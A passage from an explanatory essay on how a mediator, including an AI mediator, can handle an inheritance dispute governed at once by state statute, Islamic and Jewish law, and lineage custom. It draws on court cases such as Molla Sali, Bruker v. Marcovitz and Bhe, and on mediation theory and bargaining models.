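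The distinction affects how people draft agreements. Zalman Nechemia Goldberg, a rabbi whom Willig follows, allowed couples to adopt state rules for dividing their property, but preferred that they write out the principle rather than refer to "the laws of the State of New York". The rabbinical court's standard prenuptial agreement therefore offers "principles of equitable distribution". If a mediator writes that a family is dividing an estate "as the statute requires", an observant party may refuse to sign, even if he would have accepted the same sums without those words.

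Rabbis also disagree about what Rashba meant. Jachter takes him to mean that state law covers external matters such as taxes, but not private disputes between Jews. Willig argues that a later abridgement in the Beit Yosef, an influential commentary, misled readers by leaving out the passage that separates the two arguments, so Rashba's attack on the king's law appears to apply to the custom as well. An AI system that had learned only from the abridgement could quote it accurately and still get Rashba's ruling wrong.

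Authorities disagree more about wills than about estates without one. Moshe Feinstein, a leading American rabbi of the twentieth century, held that a will valid under state law is also valid in halakha, because the state is certain to carry it out and no act of transfer could be more effective. Most of the authorities Jachter cites disagree, arguing that the estate belongs to the halakhic heirs from the moment of death, so the dead man has nothing left to give when the will takes effect. Jews who follow this stricter view use a supplementary document to provide for wives and daughters.

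A party's past conduct may matter too. Yeshiva.co, a website on Jewish law, discusses a man who used the state's legal system to give a woman a house. Her will later left her property to her relatives instead of to him, contrary to Torah law. One argument for upholding the will is that he had shown his regard for the legal system by using it himself.

### Islamic law on living under another law

Classical Muslim jurists based the duty to obey a non-Muslim state on contract. *Muslim Minorities and Self-Restraint in Liberal Democracies* (Abou El Fadl, 1996) explains that they assumed a Muslim living in non-Muslim territory did so under an *aman*, or agreement of safe conduct. If there was no explicit agreement, Islamic law implied one, which prohibited hostile acts, fraud and treachery. Islamic law itself required him to keep the agreement, and he could face prosecution for breaking it when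 he returned to Muslim territory.

Some Muslims apply this to modern citizenship. They argue that an immigrant who signs a promise to obey the law has made such an agreement, and that a citizen by birth has made one implicitly. Abou El Fadl sees difficulties with this argument because it treats Muslims as outsiders who take part in politics only to negotiate concessions for themselves.

If the son lives in a non-Muslim country and accepts the argument, he has an Islamic reason not to defy a court that awards his mother 80,000. He can still believe that God gave her 30,000. The schools of law differ on how much that belief should trouble him. Hanafi jurists held that Islam's commercial, civil and criminal laws do not apply in non-Muslim territory. The other schools held that Islamic law still binds Muslims morally there, so breaking it is a sin even though nobody may enforce it. A Hanafi son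 would still have to ask whether inheritance is among the laws that do not apply, which is another question of classification.

In theory, classical Islamic law let Christians, Jews and some other minorities under Muslim rule have their own laws and courts. *Minority rights in Islam* (2022) adds that they could bring a case to a Muslim court if both sides agreed, so one party could not use that court to escape their community's law. Requiring both sides to consent would also be sensible for the son's family.

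Shi'ite jurists allowed a Shi'ite judge in a Sunni state to apply Sunni law as long as he did not vouch for its correctness. An AI mediator could similarly tell the family what each law provides without endorsing any of them. But the jurists also told the judge to follow his own idea of justice wherever the law left him discretion. Abou El Fadl considers that indefensible in a liberal democracy, where a judge should give reasons that everyone can assess. His objection applies with more force to an AI mediator, because it has a great deal of discretion, for example over which option to mention first.

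### Custom and outsiders

Customs treat outsiders too differently for one general rule to work. The Chagga families who farmed borrowed land had a recognised place on it but did not own it, while the Syilx held their rights in Secwépemc territory as a people, under the Fish Lake Accord.

In the example, the widow may have married in from another lineage. The brother's custom might treat her as a member, as a guest who can stay for life, or as someone with no claim. The difference matters to her because a right to stay on the plot might give her much of what she needs without a sale.

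### Disagreement among the madhhabs

The madhhabs can disagree as sharply as two separate legal systems. Most Maliki jurists held that Muslims may not live in non-Muslim territory. Shafi'i jurists held that Muslims must stay there if they have some autonomy and can protect themselves. Abou El Fadl (1994), in *Islamic Law and Muslim Minorities*, examined this debate from the eighth to the seventeenth century. The two rulings strictly conflict by the definition above, because one school requires what the other forbids. Yet each school accepts the other as valid, and a Muslim who follows only one has a clear answer.

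Muslim scholars call such disagreement *ikhtilaf* and traditionally regard it as an expected and often productive result of careful interpretation, according to Ahmad (2026) in *Islamic Chatbots in the Age of Large Language Models*. *Minority rights in Islam* quotes a principle that "a legal opinion cannot nullify another one". Abou El Fadl's explanation is that Islam has no formal church to issue a single view, and that most jurists refused to let the state decide which interpretation was authentic.

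This tolerance has limits. Ahmad notes that classical theory separates definitive from presumptive evidence, and that legitimate disagreement stays within reasonable bounds. The Qur'an states the widow's eighth and the four schools agree on it, so she is unlikely to find a madhhab that gives her a third. A mediator that told her "Muslim scholars disagree about many things" would give her false hope.

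The opposite mistake is to present one school's opinion as the view of Islam. Ahmad argues that chatbots are prone to this because their developers optimise them to produce one fluent answer. Where the schools differ, a mediator should find out which school the son follows before telling the others what his religion requires.

### Are the systems incommensurable?

State, religious and customary law may have some common standards by which a mediator could compare them. If they were incommensurable in every respect, meaning that they had no such standards, the mediator could do little except pick one or split the difference.

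People can understand and use a law that they do not accept. Rashba could say which parts of a gentile rule a Jewish court should enforce, and the Shi'ite judge could apply Sunni law correctly while thinking it mistaken. People can often compare the results of different laws too. The widow can see that 80,000 is more than 30,000 without a theory of law, and the son can work out what a gift to her would cost him.

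The claim is much stronger when it concerns which system has priority. Each system has its own rules about when to give way to the others, and those rules can also conflict. A state court may regard its inheritance statute as binding on everyone in its territory, while Rashba regarded taking an inheritance under the king's law as theft. A mediator who asks which system is right about priority must again ask which authority decides. Someone might rank the systems by a further standard, such as human rights or democratic consent, but the son could reasonably ask why that standard outranks the Qur'an.

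The family can often settle without answering him. The division in the table works because the widow and the son each accept it for reasons their own law allows, and they don't have to agree on the reasons. The plot may be different, because if a court holds that the man owned it and orders a sale so that the widow can have her third, the brother cannot waive the customary ban on selling it on the lineage's behalf. The lineage could offer to pay her the value of her share and keep the land. The elders would have to decide whether that counts as buying land that custom says nobody can sell.

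## How states and courts deal with religious and customary law

If the family's talks fail, a family member can go to court, where the outcome depends on the country. The widow's case would be strong in a state that applies one inheritance statute to everyone, but weak in one that applies Islamic inheritance law to all Muslims. States use five main arrangements, and many combine them, using one for marriage and another for land.

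| Arrangement | Who decides | Under which rules | Who reviews the decision | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State law alone | State judges | One law for everyone | Higher state courts | Marriage in England |
| Separate personal laws | Religious officials, or state judges applying religious law | Those of the person's religion | State courts, sometimes only as a formality | Muslims in Greek Thrace before 2018 |
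| Party choice through arbitration | An arbitrator the parties appoint | Those the parties choose | State courts, on limited grounds | Ontario before 2006 |
| Recognition subject to constitutional rights | State judges or customary bodies | Custom, where it respects the constitution | A constitutional court | South Africa |
| Shared jurisdiction | State and community, each for part of the subject | Each body's own | Depends on how they divide the subject | Bolivia |

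### State law alone

A state with one law for everyone must still decide whether a religious act has any legal effect. English law allows couples of most faiths to marry in their own religious ceremony, but they must give notice and hold the ceremony in a registered building with an authorised person present.

In December 1998 Nasreen Akhter and Mohammad Khan had an Islamic marriage ceremony, a *nikah*, in a London restaurant. Both knew it had no legal effect, and they agreed to hold a civil ceremony later. Akhter brought this up several times, but they never held one. They had four children and separated in 2016. When she petitioned for divorce, Khan replied that they had never been legally married.

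The High Court judge held that Akhter's marriage to Khan was void. That would have helped her, because a person in a void marriage can ask an English court for financial orders against the other spouse. The Court of Appeal, in *HM Attorney General v Akhter & Ors* (2020), overturned the ruling and held that the nikah was a "non-qualifying ceremony", which creates no marriage at all. The judges reasoned that a couple and the state must be able to tell on the day of the ceremony whether the couple are married, so the answer could not depend on a second ceremony they intended to hold or on whether they later had children. They also held that the state does not breach the right to respect for family life by declining to recognise a nikah. 1KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, reports that the Supreme Court refused permission for a further appeal. Akhter and Khan had already settled, so the ruling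 mattered mainly to other couples.

The case shows why a mediator should ask the widow how she married before telling her that the statute gives her 80,000. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, warned that a partner in a religious-only marriage has no automatic rights when the other dies. If the widow had only a nikah and her state followed the English rule, she would have no claim to a spouse's share under the statute she relies on. She would then do better under the Sunni rules her son relies on, which would still give her 30,000. In October 2025 the British government announced plans to reform the law on weddings.

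Other legislatures have moved towards a single law. In January 2025 the Indian state of Uttarakhand brought into force a Uniform Civil Code that replaces separate religious laws on marriage, divorce and inheritance. It exempts the Scheduled Tribes, many of whom follow customary law. Where there is a single law, a mediator can predict fairly well what each party would get in court, but that doesn't settle what the son's religion requires of him once he has the money.

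### Separate laws for each religion

Under a system of personal laws, a person's religion determines which family and inheritance law applies. The Philippine code is one example. Greece had a similar system for the Muslim minority in Thrace, a region in its north-east. The European Court of Human Rights considered that system in *Molla Sali v. Greece* (2018), a dispute over a man's will.

Moustafa Molla Sali, a member of Greece's Muslim minority, left everything to his wife, Chatitze, in a will he made before a notary in 2003 under the Greek Civil Code. After he died in 2008, his two sisters claimed three quarters of the estate, arguing that Islamic law governed a Muslim's inheritance and did not recognise such a will. Two Greek courts found for the widow, reasoning that a Muslim citizen could make a will like any other Greek. The Court of Cassation, the highest civil court, found for the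 sisters. It held that Islamic law was part of Greek law for Muslims, partly because of a 1913 treaty with the Ottoman Empire. When the widow later argued that nobody had asked whether her husband was a practising Muslim, the court replied that the strength of his faith had no legal effect.

The European court ruled unanimously that Greece had discriminated against her. A non-Muslim's widow would have inherited everything under the same will. Greece said it was protecting a minority, but the judges found that the treaties did not require Greece to apply Islamic law, and that Greek courts disagreed about when to apply it. They also held that members of a minority have a right to choose not to be treated as members. That choice is "completely free, provided it is informed", and both the state and the rest of the minority must respect it.

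The wording of the 1913 treaty also fits poorly with a compulsory system. It allowed Muslims to take inheritance disputes to the mufti, a Muslim religious official, "as an arbitrator" if the parties agreed.

The court objected to a state applying Islamic inheritance shares to someone who had opted out of them, not to the shares themselves. The father in the example made no will, so a court would have no such choice to honour. Since January 2018, Greek law has applied the Civil Code to a Thracian Muslim's estate unless he declared before a notary that he wanted Islamic law. On the same facts, the son would therefore have won under the old system and lost under the new one. The heirs may still care what the father would have wanted, and a mediator can ask them about it even where a judge would not.

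The Greek figures suggest that review by state courts was a weak safeguard. Between 2007 and 2014, local courts declared 866 decisions by two muftis enforceable and refused 51, or about 6%. Legal commentators whom the European court cites concluded that judges mostly approved the decisions as a formality. The low refusal rate could also mean that the muftis kept within the constitution, so the figures alone cannot show that review was weak. Still, they suggest that a mediator should be careful about reassuring a party that a court will check a religious decision.

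### Party choice and the Ontario dispute

The 2018 Greek law lets a mufti decide a family dispute only if both sides ask him to. The Oxford Human Rights Hub, in *The European Court of Human Rights Judgment in Molla Sali*, describes the government's plan as reducing the muftis to arbitration courts. States find arbitration attractive because it rests on consent. Ontario tried religious arbitration and then abandoned it for family law.

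Ontario's Arbitration Act of 1991 let parties choose the rules an arbitrator would apply, and some Jewish and Muslim bodies used it for family cases with little public attention. In 2003 Syed Mumtaz Ali, a retired lawyer, announced an Islamic Institute of Civil Justice that would arbitrate family and inheritance disputes under Islamic law. Supporters argued that Muslims should be able to use religious arbitration as Jews already did. Opponents, including the Canadian Council of Muslim Women, feared that women would agree to arbitration under pressure.

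The province asked Marion Boyd, a former attorney general, to investigate. Her report of December 2004, *Dispute Resolution in Family Law*, found no evidence that arbitration was systematically harming women. It recommended that Ontario keep religious arbitration but add safeguards, such as independent legal advice for the parties and an advance written statement of the religious principles the arbitrator would apply. The premier, Dalton McGuinty, rejected her main recommendation in September 2005 and said there would be one law for all Ontarians. Under a statute passed in 2006, a family arbitration has legal effect only if the arbitrator applies the law of Ontario or another part of Canada. As a result, Jewish and Christian tribunals also lost the ability to make legally binding family awards under religious law.

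Boyd found no evidence of harm, but arbitration is private and she could not examine unreported cases, so harm may still have occurred. However, the ban did not stop anyone from consulting a religious authority. It only ended the state's enforcement, and with it the chance to attach conditions. Couples can still take religious rules into account when they negotiate an agreement, which leaves room for mediation. Boyd's written statement would suit an AI mediator well, because the family would learn which body of rules the system was using before anyone relied on its answer.

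Other states still enforce such awards, at least in disputes about money. Two men in Austria had agreed in a contract to have arbitrators settle their disputes under Islamic law, and in 2025 a regional court in Vienna upheld the resulting award of €320,000. The court considered only whether the result violated the basic values of Austrian law, and found that it did not.

### A religious promise in a civil contract

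Parties can also promise in a contract to do something that religious law requires. In *Bruker v. Marcovitz* (2007), the Supreme Court of Canada had to decide whether a court could award damages for breaking such a promise.

Stephanie Bruker and Jessel Marcovitz married in 1969 and negotiated a divorce settlement in 1980, each with a lawyer. They agreed to go before the rabbinical authorities in Montreal immediately after the civil divorce to obtain a *get*, a Jewish divorce, which only the husband can give. Without one, Bruker could remarry under Canadian law but not under Jewish law, and Jewish law would treat any later children as illegitimate. The civil divorce became final in 1981, when Bruker was 31, but Marcovitz refused to give her the *get* for 15 years.

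The trial judge awarded Bruker $47,500, made up of $2,500 for each year of delay and $10,000 for losing the chance to have children whom Jewish law considered legitimate. Quebec's Court of Appeal reversed the award because Marcovitz's promise was religious in substance and therefore only a moral obligation. The Supreme Court restored the award by seven votes to two. The majority held that people can turn a moral obligation into a legal one by contract. No judge had to decide a question of Jewish doctrine, such as whether a particular get was valid. Marcovitz also relied on his freedom of religion, but the majority found that the harm to Bruker and to the public interest in equality outweighed any burden on that freedom.

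Justices Deschamps and Charron dissented. They pointed out that Bruker was free to remarry under state law, so her loss existed only because of religious rules. In their view, a court could not award damages for that loss without giving effect to those rules, which a neutral state should not do. The objection is strongest against the $10,000, since Canadian law does not treat the children of a second marriage as illegitimate. It is weaker against the rest of the damages, because Marcovitz had made an agreement with Bruker and she had kept her side of it.

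The wording of the promise helped her, because a judge can tell whether a man went before a rabbinical court without knowing any Jewish law. A mediator drafting a settlement for the family could likewise use terms that a court can check, such as "The brother will ask the elders by 1 March whether the widow may stay in the house" rather than "the brother will respect custom". Not every country would enforce even the clearer version, and the two dissents show that the point was open to dispute in Canada.

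### Custom under a constitution

South Africa's constitution recognises customary law, but judges may strike down customary rules that violate constitutional rights. The main inheritance case is the Constitutional Court's *Nonkululeko Letta Bhe v Magistrate, Khayelitsha*.

Vuyo Mgolombane, a carpenter, died without a will in 2002. He had lived with Nontupheko Bhe, a domestic worker, in a temporary shelter near Cape Town, and they had two daughters, aged about eight and one. He had bought the land with state housing subsidies and was collecting materials to build a house. A magistrate applied a 1927 statute under which the estates of many black South Africans followed "Black law and custom". The official version of that custom let only male relatives inherit, so the magistrate appointed Mgolombane's father, who lived in another province, as sole heir. The father planned to sell the property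 to pay for the funeral.

The court struck down the relevant part of the 1927 statute as racist and the male-only rule as discriminatory. Still, Deputy Chief Justice Langa wrote that the constitution requires custom to be "accommodated, not merely tolerated", and that a customary rule is not invalid just because it differs from a statute.

He also explained that the old rule was meant to provide for everyone who depended on the property. The heir took it over with a duty to support them, so he was closer to a manager than an owner. In cities, heirs now often took the property without supporting the dependents.

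Langa thought the version in statutes and textbooks often distorted living custom, in which widows were already taking over land and other assets. The court had to decide whether to repair the customary rule or replace it. According to the synopsis of *Bhe and Others v Khayelitsha Magistrate and Others* (2004), the majority ordered that such estates follow the general Intestate Succession Act, with special provision for polygynous marriages. Justice Ngcobo dissented in part and would have developed the rule so that women could inherit too. *To Develop or Not to Develop the Customary Law*, a comment on the case, focuses on the majority's choice not to develop the rule. Replacing it protected the daughters immediately but moved their inheritance out of customary law.

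The majority left heirs free to agree on a different division, but officials must check that the agreement is genuine and that stronger relatives have not exploited weaker ones. An AI mediator has no such official unless its designers provide one.

In *Ram Charan v. Sukhram* (July 2025), the heirs of a woman from the Gond, a tribal people in India, claimed her share of her father's property. Lower courts rejected the claim because the heirs could not prove a custom that let women inherit. India's Supreme Court reversed. Nobody had proved a custom that excluded women either, and the court would not assume one, so the burden of proof decided the case. An assistant that doesn't know a group's custom and says "traditionally, only men inherit" makes the assumption that the court rejected.

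### Tikanga in New Zealand

In *Ellis v R* (2022), the Supreme Court of New Zealand considered *tikanga*, the body of Māori values, practices and law, in a criminal case whose defendant was not Māori. Peter Ellis, a childcare worker, was convicted in 1993 of sexual offences against seven children. The court gave him permission to appeal in July 2019, and he died five weeks later. The judges had to decide whether his appeal could continue and asked the lawyers whether tikanga was relevant.

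The court allowed the appeal to continue by three votes to two. The majority relied mainly on the strength of the appeal and the public interest in fair trials, while the dissenters thought the interests of the complainants and their families should prevail. Tikanga did not determine the vote. In a separate judgment, the court unanimously set aside the convictions (McNeil, 2022).

The case matters more for what the judges said about tikanga in general. All five agreed that the common law recognises tikanga where it is relevant. Three of them also abandoned the colonial tests, which required a custom to be certain, consistent, reasonable and not repugnant to justice. Justice Glazebrook thought the certainty test was based on a misunderstanding of tikanga, which adapts to new conditions and varies from place to place. She objected to the reasonableness and repugnancy tests because they were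 based on the assumption that Western values were superior. But she accepted that tikanga cannot override a statute.

A mediator can more easily copy how the court learned about tikanga than its legal reasoning. Without a judge's order, the lawyers for both sides agreed to hold a *wānanga*, a meeting of tikanga experts, who had no connection to Ellis or the complainants. *Statement of Tikanga* (Mead and Temara, 2020) describes the two-day meeting and sets out its conclusions, which all the experts supported. The widow and the brother could likewise agree on whom to ask about the lineage's rules, although complete outsiders may not know one lineage's practice.

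The experts in *Ellis* agreed with one another. *Weaving tikanga Māori and the common law into new cloth*, a commentary by the law firm Chapman Tripp, points out that lower courts have little guidance when the parties dispute what tikanga requires. Such a dispute is more likely in the example, where the brother would keep the land if his account is right.

### Shachar's shared jurisdiction

In each of these arrangements, one body usually controls the whole dispute. Ayelet Shachar, a legal and political theorist, argued in *Multicultural Jurisdictions* (2001) that this forces people to choose between their rights and their community. Women may lose rights within a religious community if the state gives it full control of family law, but believers have to seek justice outside their community if the state keeps full control. Shachar proposed dividing each subject into "sub-matters" and splitting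 them between the community and the state.

Shachar's scheme, which she called "transformative accommodation", would divide control of a legal matter between a community and the state. In a divorce, for example, the community could control the ending of the marriage, because marriage helps to determine who belongs to the community, while the state would control the division of property and support. Neither could complete a divorce alone, which Shachar called the "no monopoly" rule. She also wanted clear points at which a person could switch from one authority to the other. If a religious court failed to provide a remedy for an issue under its control, the person could take that issue to the state. Shachar expected this threat to encourage communities to treat their members better.

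One objection is that people trade concessions in one sub-matter for concessions in another. Because only the husband can give a get, he may demand money or custody in return. Canada's justice minister, Doug Lewis, described this problem to Parliament in 1990 when he introduced a law that lets a court refuse relief to a spouse who will not remove a religious barrier to remarriage. The law supports part of Shachar's argument, because the state used its control over the civil side of divorce to influence the religious side. It also shows that the division needs constant supervision, and the right to switch does little to help someone who would lose her family by using it.

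In the example, the lineage might decide whether the dead man could leave the plot to anyone, while the statute or an agreement governed the savings. If the lineage kept the plot and left the widow without a home, she could reopen the land question in court. A mediator can propose this arrangement, but every party has to accept it, including any elders whose decision it relies on.

### Ecuador, Bolivia and Ethiopia

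Some constitutions already divide jurisdiction between Indigenous and state authorities, though not in the way Shachar proposes. Ecuador's 2008 constitution lets Indigenous authorities resolve internal disputes in their territories under their own law, and guarantees that women take part. In 2014 Ecuador's Constitutional Court reserved crimes against life for the ordinary courts. Bolivia's 2009 constitution gives Indigenous and ordinary courts equal rank, but a 2010 law removed many subjects from Indigenous courts, including agrarian law, except for the distribution of land within a community that holds it collectively. If the brother lived in Bolivia, he would therefore have to show that the plot was collective land before his community could decide who should farm it.

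Ethiopia's 1995 constitution allows religious and customary courts to hear family and personal disputes if the parties agree. In 2004 the House of the Federation, which interprets the constitution, overturned a Sharia court's inheritance ruling because Kedija Beshir had not accepted that court's jurisdiction. A mediator without a court's power is closest to this arrangement, because it has no authority over anyone who has not agreed to take part. The daughter does not agree to be bound by her brother's law or her mother's merely by staying silent.

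### Treating the dispute as a conflict of laws

Judges have long dealt with cases that involve the laws of several countries, such as the estate of a French citizen who dies in Spain. The rules for choosing between those laws make up the field of conflict of laws. Knop, Michaels and Riles (2012) argue in *From Multiculturalism to Technique* that its methods could help with disputes over religion and culture. Feminist debate over veiling and polygamy had reached an impasse because it seemed to require a choice between women's rights and respect for a minority's culture. Knop and her co-authors would replace that choice with narrower technical questions.

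In the field's standard technique, a judge first classifies the issue, for example as one of marriage, property or inheritance. She then looks for a connecting factor, such as the location of land or the nationality of the deceased, that links the issue to one legal system. Different systems can govern different issues in the same case. Finally, under the public policy exception, she can refuse to apply a foreign rule if its result would violate her own state's basic values.

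| Issue in the example | Classification | Possible connecting factor | Where it might lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the widow married to the dead man? | Marriage | Place and form of the ceremony | The law of the place where they married |
| Could he leave the plot to anyone? | Property | How he acquired the plot | The lineage's rules, if the lineage allotted it |
| Who inherits the savings? | Inheritance | His home, or a choice he made in his lifetime | The statute, unless he chose Islamic law |

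With this method, a judge can apply the lineage's rules to the plot without having to apply them to the savings. She can also reject one result without calling a whole religion unjust. The Vienna court took this approach when it examined the €320,000 award rather than Islamic law in general. According to the European Court of Human Rights, courts in Europe generally apply Islamic law only as foreign law, through rules of this kind.

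*Molla Sali* also shows how a court can get the first step wrong by using a legal system's own categories to decide that the system applies. The Greek Court of Cassation applied Islamic law partly because the property was *mulkia*, meaning that the dead man held it in full ownership. But as the European court understood it, mulkia is itself a concept of Islamic law and matters only if Islamic law already governs the estate. An AI mediator would make a similar mistake if it concluded that the statute governed the plot because the plot was "part of the estate" in the statute's sense.

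Choosing a connecting factor does not settle the disagreement about authority, because a state judge makes that choice by her own state's rules. A mediator cannot impose a connecting factor on the son, but it can still use the table as an agenda, because the family may agree about the marriage and the plot even if they disagree about the savings.

According to a review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, the article was also meant to correct a habit of attributing conflicts to culture while neglecting economics. The widow's dispute with the brother may be partly economic, if she wants the plot sold only because she has nowhere else to live.

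## What neutrality requires of a mediator

A judge who applies conflict-of-laws rules doesn't have to be neutral between legal systems, because she holds her office under one of them. A mediator has no such office. The widow, the son and the brother will all expect the mediator to be neutral, but they may mean different things by neutrality.

### Three senses of neutrality

Neutrality between parties means not favouring anyone. The mediator gives everyone the same chance to speak, keeps their confidences and gains nothing if one side does well. Neutrality about outcomes means having no preference among the settlements the parties might reach, so the mediator doesn't mind whether the widow receives 30,000 or 80,000. Neutrality between normative systems means not judging one party's law by the standards of another's.

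A mediator can be neutral in some of these ways but not others. Someone who likes the widow and the son equally, and would be content with any settlement, may still favour state law by explaining "what the law says" and meaning only the statute. Another mediator might refuse to help write a settlement that leaves the widow homeless. That mediator is not neutral about outcomes, but the condition favours no legal system, because the widow could get a home through her statutory share, a gift from her son or a customary right to stay on the plot.

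Professional rules on neutrality deal mostly with neutrality between the parties. *Mediating Multiculturally* (Menkel-Meadow and Abramson, 2011) explains that the American Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators require an impartial mediator and a sound process, but do not make the mediator responsible for whether the agreement is fair. The standards are based on the assumption that a fair process will lead to a fair result. That assumption is harder to make when the parties disagree about which law defines a fair result.

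### Waldman's three models

Mediators also differ in how they use norms. Waldman (1997), in *Identifying the Role of Social Norms in Mediation*, distinguished three models. In norm-generating mediation, the mediator invites the parties to create the norms to guide their agreement. In norm-educating mediation, the mediator tells them which social or legal norms bear on the dispute but does not press them to follow any. In norm-advocating mediation, the mediator also argues for including those norms in the agreement.

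Norm generation looks the most neutral, but it would treat the three laws equally only by making all of them optional. It may suit neighbours arguing about noise. The son, however, would take an invitation to create a rule about his mother's share as an invitation to replace a verse of the Qur'an. The brother would answer that only the elders could change the lineage's rules. The widow might object too, because her statutory right would become one suggestion among several.

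According to *Has the evaluative label outlived its usefulness* (Kluwer Mediation Blog, 2013), Waldman considers divorce the typical setting for norm education. In an ordinary divorce, the mediator has one law to explain. In this family, explaining only the statute would rank it above religious and customary law. Explaining all three would be fairer but harder. The mediator can quote the statute in a sentence, but has to learn the custom from people who may disagree about it, so an honest account of the custom will sound less certain. The parties could easily mistake that uncertainty for a weakness in the brother's claim.

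In norm advocacy, the mediator insists that social norms be followed. Waldman found this model in disputes about medical ethics, the environment, zoning and discrimination, where the mediator becomes "to some degree, a safeguarder of social norms and values". In the widow's dispute with her son, a mediator who insisted on the statute would be enforcing her claim.

She could instead insist only on what the two laws on the savings have in common. Both give the widow at least 30,000, the son at least 80,000 and the daughter at least 70,000. Those minimums add up to 180,000 and leave 60,000 to negotiate. This favours neither law, but the mediator is still imposing a restriction. It would stop the widow from giving her whole share to her children, even though both laws allow her to.

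Riskin (1996), in *Understanding Mediators' Orientations, Strategies, and Techniques*, classified mediators by style, partly to help people choose a mediator. A facilitative mediator helps the parties assess their positions and make their own proposals. An evaluative mediator gives an opinion, for example by predicting what a court would do. Riskin also distinguished mediators who define the problem narrowly, as a question of legal shares, from those who define it more broadly, to include questions such as where the widow will live.

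An evaluative mediator in this family has to decide whose judgment to predict, because a party may be likely to lose in a state court but not before a council of elders. A facilitative mediator has the same difficulty, because her questions can also make one system the standard. If she asks the son what he thinks a court would do but never asks the widow what a scholar of Islamic law would say, she has made the statute the starting point without expressing an opinion. Defining the problem broadly helps the widow if she mainly needs a home, but it may annoy the brother, who does not see the custom as a means to something else.

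### Bargaining in the shadow of several laws

Which law a mediator mentions matters because most families settle without a judge. Mnookin and Kornhauser (1979), in *Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law*, reported that couples probably contested fewer than 10% of American divorces in court. Judges rarely examined the agreements made in the rest. In Connecticut, the average hearing for an uncontested divorce took four minutes. Mnookin and Kornhauser therefore saw divorce law mainly as the background to bargains that couples make themselves.

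"Bargaining in the Shadow of the Law" (Mnookin and Kornhauser, 1979) argues that the result a court would impose gives each side "bargaining chips". In its simplest example, the law always gives custody to the mother and two weekends a month to the father. Neither parent will accept less than the court would give them, but both may gain from a trade, such as more money for her and more time with the children for him. The paper lists four other influences on a bargain: the parents' preferences, their uncertainty about the court's decision and attitudes to risk, the costs of negotiating or suing, and the tactics they use against each other.

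Their model has one law in the background, and this family has two laws that divide the savings. Let p be the chance that the statute will govern the savings, and suppose that the Sunni rules will govern them otherwise. Leaving aside costs, each heir can expect on average:

- Widow: 80,000p + 30,000(1 − p)
- Son: 80,000p + 140,000(1 − p)
- Daughter: 80,000p + 70,000(1 − p)

| | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 | Change |
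|---|---|---|---|
| Widow | 55,000 | 75,000 | +20,000 |
| Son | 110,000 | 86,000 | −24,000 |
| Daughter | 75,000 | 79,000 | +4,000 |

Suppose the family at first thinks the two laws are equally likely to govern, so p is 0.5. The mediator then says that a court would almost certainly apply the statute, and everyone raises p to 0.9. Her remark reduces the amount the son can expect to receive by 24,000 before anyone has made an offer. Each rise of ten percentage points costs him 6,000.

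The family may still need to hear the remark. If the widow thinks p is 0.9 and her son thinks it is 0.5, she expects 75,000 and he expects 110,000. That would leave the daughter 55,000, which is less than either law gives her. They are unlikely to settle until their estimates are closer, and a mediator who knows the local courts can help with that.

The cost of a lawsuit also makes agreement easier. An example is the division of 60,000 for the widow, 100,000 for the son and 80,000 for the daughter. If the widow and son cared only about money and ignored legal costs, she would accept it only if she thought p was at most 0.6, and he would accept it only if he thought p was at least two thirds. So if they agreed about p, at least one of them would refuse. But if each expected to spend 5,000 on a lawsuit, she would accept at any p up to 0.7 and he would accept at any p above about 0.58. If both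 estimated p at 0.65, they would prefer the settlement to going to court.

These figures are averages, and people differ in how they feel about risk. Mnookin and Kornhauser imagined parents drawing straws for custody. Each has an even chance of getting the child, but a parent who dreads losing may accept much less than half the child's time to avoid the draw. The widow's 55,000 is the average of 80,000 and 30,000. If she could not live on 30,000, she might accept 45,000 to avoid the risk.

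The formula also assumes that people think about their claims in this way. *The Elusive Shadow of the Law*, a small interview study of recently divorced men and women, starts from the hypothesis that the law's influence depends on how people frame their claims, how they use lawyers and whom they ask for information. A son who believes that God fixed his share may demand 140,000 whatever the courts are likely to do. He would then be refusing to bargain over p, and a mediator who kept discussing the odds would be wasting time.

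A single value for p also obscures the separate questions it depends on, which are whether a court would recognise the widow's marriage, whether anyone would sue and whether the family would obey the judgment. An AI mediator that doesn't know which country the family lives in has no basis for any estimate, but people may change their offers anyway if it sounds confident.

Religious law can also give a party bargaining power. The chapter by Menkel-Meadow and Abramson includes an invented case about Hannah and Yoav, an ultra-Orthodox couple in Brooklyn. Hannah wants a *get*, or Jewish divorce, from Yoav. He asks for $500,000, almost all her savings, although a New York court would award him no more than $250,000. She is willing to pay $375,000, so the *get* is worth at least $125,000 to her. A mediator who considered only the court's likely award would not understand why she was offering so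 much. The chapter concludes that the mediator may help them settle, because Hannah knows what a court would do and could realistically go to one.

Parties can also design a settlement so that less depends on p. Mnookin and Kornhauser borrow an example from the economist Thomas Schelling. Two people would each give a million dollars to the Red Cross if the other did, but neither trusts the other to pay. If they divide the gifts into small instalments, neither risks much at a time. Similarly, the son could pay his mother the promised 30,000 in stages, for as long as she does not sue. Each could then respond to a broken promise without first finding out which court would enforce it.

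### Forum shopping

A party can try to change p by forum shopping, which means choosing the court, council or elder most likely to decide in its favour. The anthropologist Keebet von Benda-Beckmann gave the classic account in 1981, based on fieldwork among the Minangkabau of West Sumatra, Indonesia. Villagers there could take a dispute to state courts and officials, or to the customary authorities of a lineage, a neighbourhood or the village.

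*Forum shopping and shopping forums* (Lund, 2021) discusses a dispute over a fishpond. People mostly agreed about whose pond it was and what everyone had done, and they hardly disputed the rules. They disagreed about which institution had the authority to interpret those actions, for example to decide whether the owner should have been asked in a particular way to give the pond to the community.

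Von Benda-Beckmann also made the less familiar point that forums shop for disputes. Village institutions used disputes for their own political purposes, and sometimes an institution that was a party to a dispute presented itself as a neutral judge. Lund explains that institutions gain authority this way, because people who ask an institution to recognise their claim also recognise its authority to do so. An institution may have little authority over a subject until people start bringing it their disputes.

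A family that asks a chatbot who should inherit gives it a little of the authority that a court or council might otherwise have had, and the company that sells the chatbot gains business. Chatbots also make forum shopping very easy. A widow can put her question to five of them, or to one of them in five different ways, and show her son only the answer she likes. A mediator that receives a chatbot's answer should ask to see the question.

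Not everyone can choose where to take a dispute, however. Lund notes that a customary institution may refuse to hear a woman's claim to land because it does not recognise that women can own any, while a state court may expect a tax receipt or an official identity card. If the elders would not let the widow speak, a proposal that they decide about the plot is not neutral between the parties, even if the mediator thinks she is respecting the brother's law.

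### Telling people about a law they have not chosen

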